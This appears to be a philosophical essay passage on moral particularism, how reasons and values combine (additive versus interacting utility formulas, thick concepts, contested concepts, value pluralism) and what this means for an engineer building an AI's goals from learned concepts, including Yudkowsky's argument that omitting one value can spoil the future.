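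Particularists reply that even if some principle fit all the cases, holism would make that a "cosmic accident". This matters to an engineer because a rule that fits known cases by accident may fail in new ones. But the fit would be an accident only if nothing deeper explained it, and holism alone doesn't show that.

Selim Berker has argued that it's hard to see what particularists mean when they say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act, because they seem committed to the view that no finite rule takes the reasons in a case and gives the verdict.

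Another response to holism is to include the context in the reason itself. Being funny sometimes counts against a remark, but being funny, inoffensive and welcome to everyone present perhaps never does. However, such large combinations rarely recur, so an engineer would have very few labelled examples of each.

Some reasons may not vary. In *Ethics without reasons*, Crisp (2007) finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Rebecca Stangl argues for a broader asymmetry, in which virtues can count for or against an act but vices always count against it. Mercy, for example, can make an act worse if it leads to serious injustice. If either is right, the engineer could fix the sign of some terms in advance and check fewer cases for reversals.

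### What interactions cost

Ten yes-or-no concepts can occur in 1,024 combinations. A rule that can treat every combination differently has a constant and 1,023 coefficients: 10 for single concepts, 45 for pairs, 120 for triples, and so on up to one for all ten. If concepts interact only in pairs, the rule has 55 coefficients besides the constant. With 30 concepts, the full rule has more than a billion coefficients, while the pairwise rule has 465.

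If nothing else is known about the coefficients, people have to judge at least one case for each. Plain compositionality is too weak to reduce that number. It allows any function of the ten concepts, including a table of 1,024 separate verdicts, and someone who has filled in half of that table has learned nothing about the other half.

The engineer could instead ask people to rate whole situations without separating them into parts. Sotala argues against treating preferences as units with no internal structure, because preferences treated this way give no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala's explanation is that this did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A record showing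 only that people preferred unlimited ownership would not have supported that decision, because it would leave out why they wanted it.

Decision theorists have worked out when a simple sum is safe. The standard account is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook of multi-attribute utility theory. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if people's ranking of options that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the other attributes are, as long as these are held fixed. If this is true of every group, at least three attributes matter, and the attributes vary continuously (with a few other technical conditions), then some sum gives the right ranking:

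V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

A tenant comparing flats by rent, floor area and commute may well meet these conditions. She prefers a lower rent whatever the floor area, and how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute may not depend on the floor area either. The torture case doesn't meet the conditions, because pleasure raises the value from 0 to 1 when nobody suffers, but pleasure in suffering lowers it from −5 to −8.

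Choices under uncertainty need a stricter condition called additive independence, which says that people care how likely each attribute is but not which attributes occur together. The engineer can test it by offering two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A torturer enjoys his victim's suffering (−8) | Nothing happens (0) | −4 |
| Second gamble | Someone enjoys a harmless pleasure (+1) | Someone suffers and nobody enjoys it (−5) | −2 |

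Both gambles give a 50% chance of pleasure and a 50% chance of suffering, so any formula that adds a value for pleasure to a value for suffering rates them equally. Anyone who prefers the second gamble is treating the two concepts as interacting, so that the value of one depends on whether the other is present. The engineer could run this test on each pair of concepts before choosing a formula, or 45 pairs for ten concepts.

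There is also a condition between the two extremes. If people's attitudes to gambles on any group of attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others, the formula is either a sum or

1 + kV = (1 + kw₁v₁)(1 + kw₂v₂)(1 + kw₃v₃)…

where each v runs from 0 to 1, each w is a weight, and the single number k controls every interaction. This is far cheaper than 1,023 coefficients. But it can't represent a reason that changes sides, or one that matters only when something else is present, so it doesn't cover the torturer or the rule about third parties.

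### Must there be a pattern?

People learn moral words from a limited number of cases, so they can't be estimating a billion unrelated coefficients. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) use this kind of fact to argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. We learn to use "right" from examples and then apply it to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, it's hard to see what we would have learned.

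They begin with a judgement that keeps reversing. An act breaks a promise, so it seems wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and it seems right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and it seems wrong again. Adding up reasons with fixed values can produce these reversals, so they needn't be evidence for particularism. If the broken promise always counts for −2, the life saved for +10 and the later deaths for −30, the total goes from −2 to 8 to −22, and the verdict changes each time.

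Particularists can reply that only someone who shares the moral concern can see the pattern, and that right acts have no common "shape" in non-moral terms. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) gives a limited defence of this position against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Others think that moral skill is real but may fail in utterly new situations, and so doesn't require a pattern covering every case. An AI that greatly changes the world would create many such situations.

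The pattern argument is convincing about learners with finite brains, who must be using some finite rule. But that rule could be as unreadable as a network's weights, so the argument supports training a network to judge whole cases more than it supports building its judgements from concepts an engineer has chosen.

Dancy allows that some facts are default reasons, meaning that they are reasons unless something interferes. When pain is bad, no further explanation is needed, but when it isn't, something must explain why. An engineer could make a similar compromise by starting with one coefficient for each concept and adding an interaction only where people's judgements require it. If most interactions are zero, she needs far fewer than 1,023 coefficients.

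*Turning on Default Reasons* argues that particularists aren't entitled to this compromise. If anything can be a reason in the right context, then pain has no special status compared with the colour of someone's shoelaces. Most ways of distinguishing the two are implausible or too weak to give pain a special status. An engineer could settle for a statistical version, on which pain is usually bad and shoelace colour usually doesn't matter. She could use this to decide which coefficients to estimate first, but not to tell when an exception had arisen.

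Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. To apply this rule, a system has to know that it hasn't missed a relevant fact. It can't learn this from accurate readouts of the concepts on its list, because the list itself may be incomplete.

### Thick concepts and typical cases

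Some ordinary words already contain an interaction. "Cruel" applies to the torturer's pleasure but not to the stranger's ice cream, so a single readout for cruelty could replace t and many other terms in the formula. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" because they seem to both describe an act and evaluate it.

Philosophers disagree about whether description and evaluation can be separated in "thick" concepts such as cruelty. One could try to define cruelty as causing suffering for enjoyment or through indifference, and then add that this is bad. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this may not work. Without understanding why people object to cruelty, someone might be unable to predict which new acts people would call cruel, however many examples they had seen. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who considers the two inseparable in thick concepts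 must also accept a radical form of holism and particularism. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, replies that any mismatch between evaluative and descriptive words has general causes that aren't specific to evaluation.

The engineer can mostly avoid this dispute, because she only needs the network to apply "cruel" as people do. Williams thought an outside observer could learn to follow a community's use of a thick concept by understanding the concept's point, without sharing the community's values. A network trained on human writing may be able to do the same.

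But she still has to decide how much weight cruelty gets, and that weight may vary. Dancy claims that almost all the standard thick concepts can count in favour of an action in some cases and against it in others. For example, it is considerate to bring a tired torturer a cool drink, but that hardly counts in favour of doing it. If he is right, she would need interactions between thick concepts too, though probably fewer of them.

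"Pet fish" raises a different problem, because a typical pet fish, such as a goldfish, is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Suppose people rate a goldfish 0.5 as an example of a pet, 0.5 as an example of a fish and 0.95 as an example of a pet fish. Multiplying the first two ratings gives 0.25, and taking the lower one gives 0.5, both well below 0.95. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore concluded in 1996 that prototypes, or mental summaries of typical cases, don't compose. They thought concepts do, so they argued that concepts can't be prototypes. Defenders of prototypes answer that people also use what they know about the world, such as what lives in a goldfish bowl. That is plausible as psychology, but it means the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" don't determine the prototype of "pet fish".

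This affects readouts because a mean-difference direction is an average over examples and may measure how typical a case is. A typical lie serves the liar, and a typical kindness is practical help. Praising an awful dinner is a typical kind lie, but it is a poor example of both a lie and a kindness, so both readings might be low. The engineer should instead label examples by whether they belong to the concept, and include plenty of untypical cases. Readouts that track membership can be combined without this problem, just as a goldfish is completely a pet and completely a fish.

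### Disputed concepts and conflicting values

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts such as democracy, art and social justice as "essentially contested". One of his conditions is that the concept has several parts, which different users rank differently. These users disagree about how to combine the parts, so perfect readouts of each part won't resolve their dispute.

Suppose a landlord raises an elderly tenant's rent to the market level, as the lease allows. The increase scores +1 for respecting the agreement and −1 for meeting her needs. Someone who weights the agreement at 0.8 and her needs at 0.2 rates the fairness of the increase at +0.6. Someone with the opposite weights rates it at −0.6. A network trained on both people's labels might rate it at 0, which both of them reject.

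Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth*, argues that the trouble goes deeper than disagreement between people. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that truths connect with one another while lies don't fit in. Queloz calls a domain systematic if its truths are consistent and support one another. (This is different from Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, which concerns what a thinker can think.)

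His example, from Nicholas Rescher, is a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single x. If someone deletes the fact that the x isn't in the third column, we can still infer it from the facts that there is exactly one x, that it isn't in the first or third row, and that it isn't in the third square of the second row. In a systematic domain, an AI could therefore fill gaps in its training data and find errors by looking for contradictions.

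Value pluralists deny that ethics works like this. They hold that there are many distinct values, that some inevitably conflict, and that there is often no common scale for weighing them. Two contradictory beliefs about geography can't both be true, but a doctor may be right that honesty requires her to tell a patient something and also right that kindness requires her not to. If pluralists are right, an engineer who finds conflicting labels can't assume that one of them is a mistake, or infer a missing verdict from the ones she has.

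On this view there are no correct weights for her to discover, so a formula with fixed weights would partly be her own decision. Queloz adds that people can still have good reasons for putting honesty first in a particular case, but that those reasons depend on the case rather than on a general rule for trading honesty against other values.

Utilitarians reject the starting point of Queloz's argument, because they think all values come down to one. Even if they are wrong, some moral verdicts help predict others. The simulated agents that Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths trained did better on unfamiliar actions when they judged similarity more as people do. But that experiment left out conflicts between values, so Queloz's argument is most worrying for dilemmas, where the engineer most needs a rule for combining values.

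### Leaving something out

A list of concepts can also be too short. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that losing one component of human values could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all of these components but lacks boredom, so it replays one perfect experience forever. Another mind values the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether the discovery or friendship is real. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He claims that several omissions would be this bad, not that all of them would.

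Whether he is right depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future needs novelty, enjoyment and contact with reality, and an AI has three units of effort to divide among them. If total value is the product of the three amounts, an even split gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. An AI whose goal omits novelty would put 1.5 units into each of the other two and none into novelty, so the true value would be 0. Suppose instead that each amount has diminishing returns and total value is the sum of their square roots. The even split then gives 3, and the AI that omits novelty gets 2 × √1.5 ≈ 2.45, about 82% of the maximum. Values that add up are easier to specify, and omitting one does less damage. Yudkowsky's examples seem closer to the product, since endless repetition would spoil the enjoyment as well.

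*But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how far this argument goes. One reason for doubt is that the argument works best against goals that people write by hand. A network that has read millions of human stories has surely learned that people get bored. But an engineer who builds a goal from chosen concepts is still writing a list, even if the network supplies every item. A plan like Byrnes's, which uses one learned concept of human flourishing, is less likely to leave something out, but it gives the engineer no separate parts to check.

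Limited targets avoid much of this. Herd's goal of following instructions might need only four yes-or-no concepts: whether this person is entitled to give instructions, whether the AI has understood what he wants, whether he would object to a side effect, and whether he has told it to stop. The engineer could decide all 16 combinations by hand. However, "what he wants" can contain any other concept. If the tenant asks for a fair rent, the AI needs some idea of fairness. But it only needs to know what he means by "fair", and it can ask him when that is unclear.
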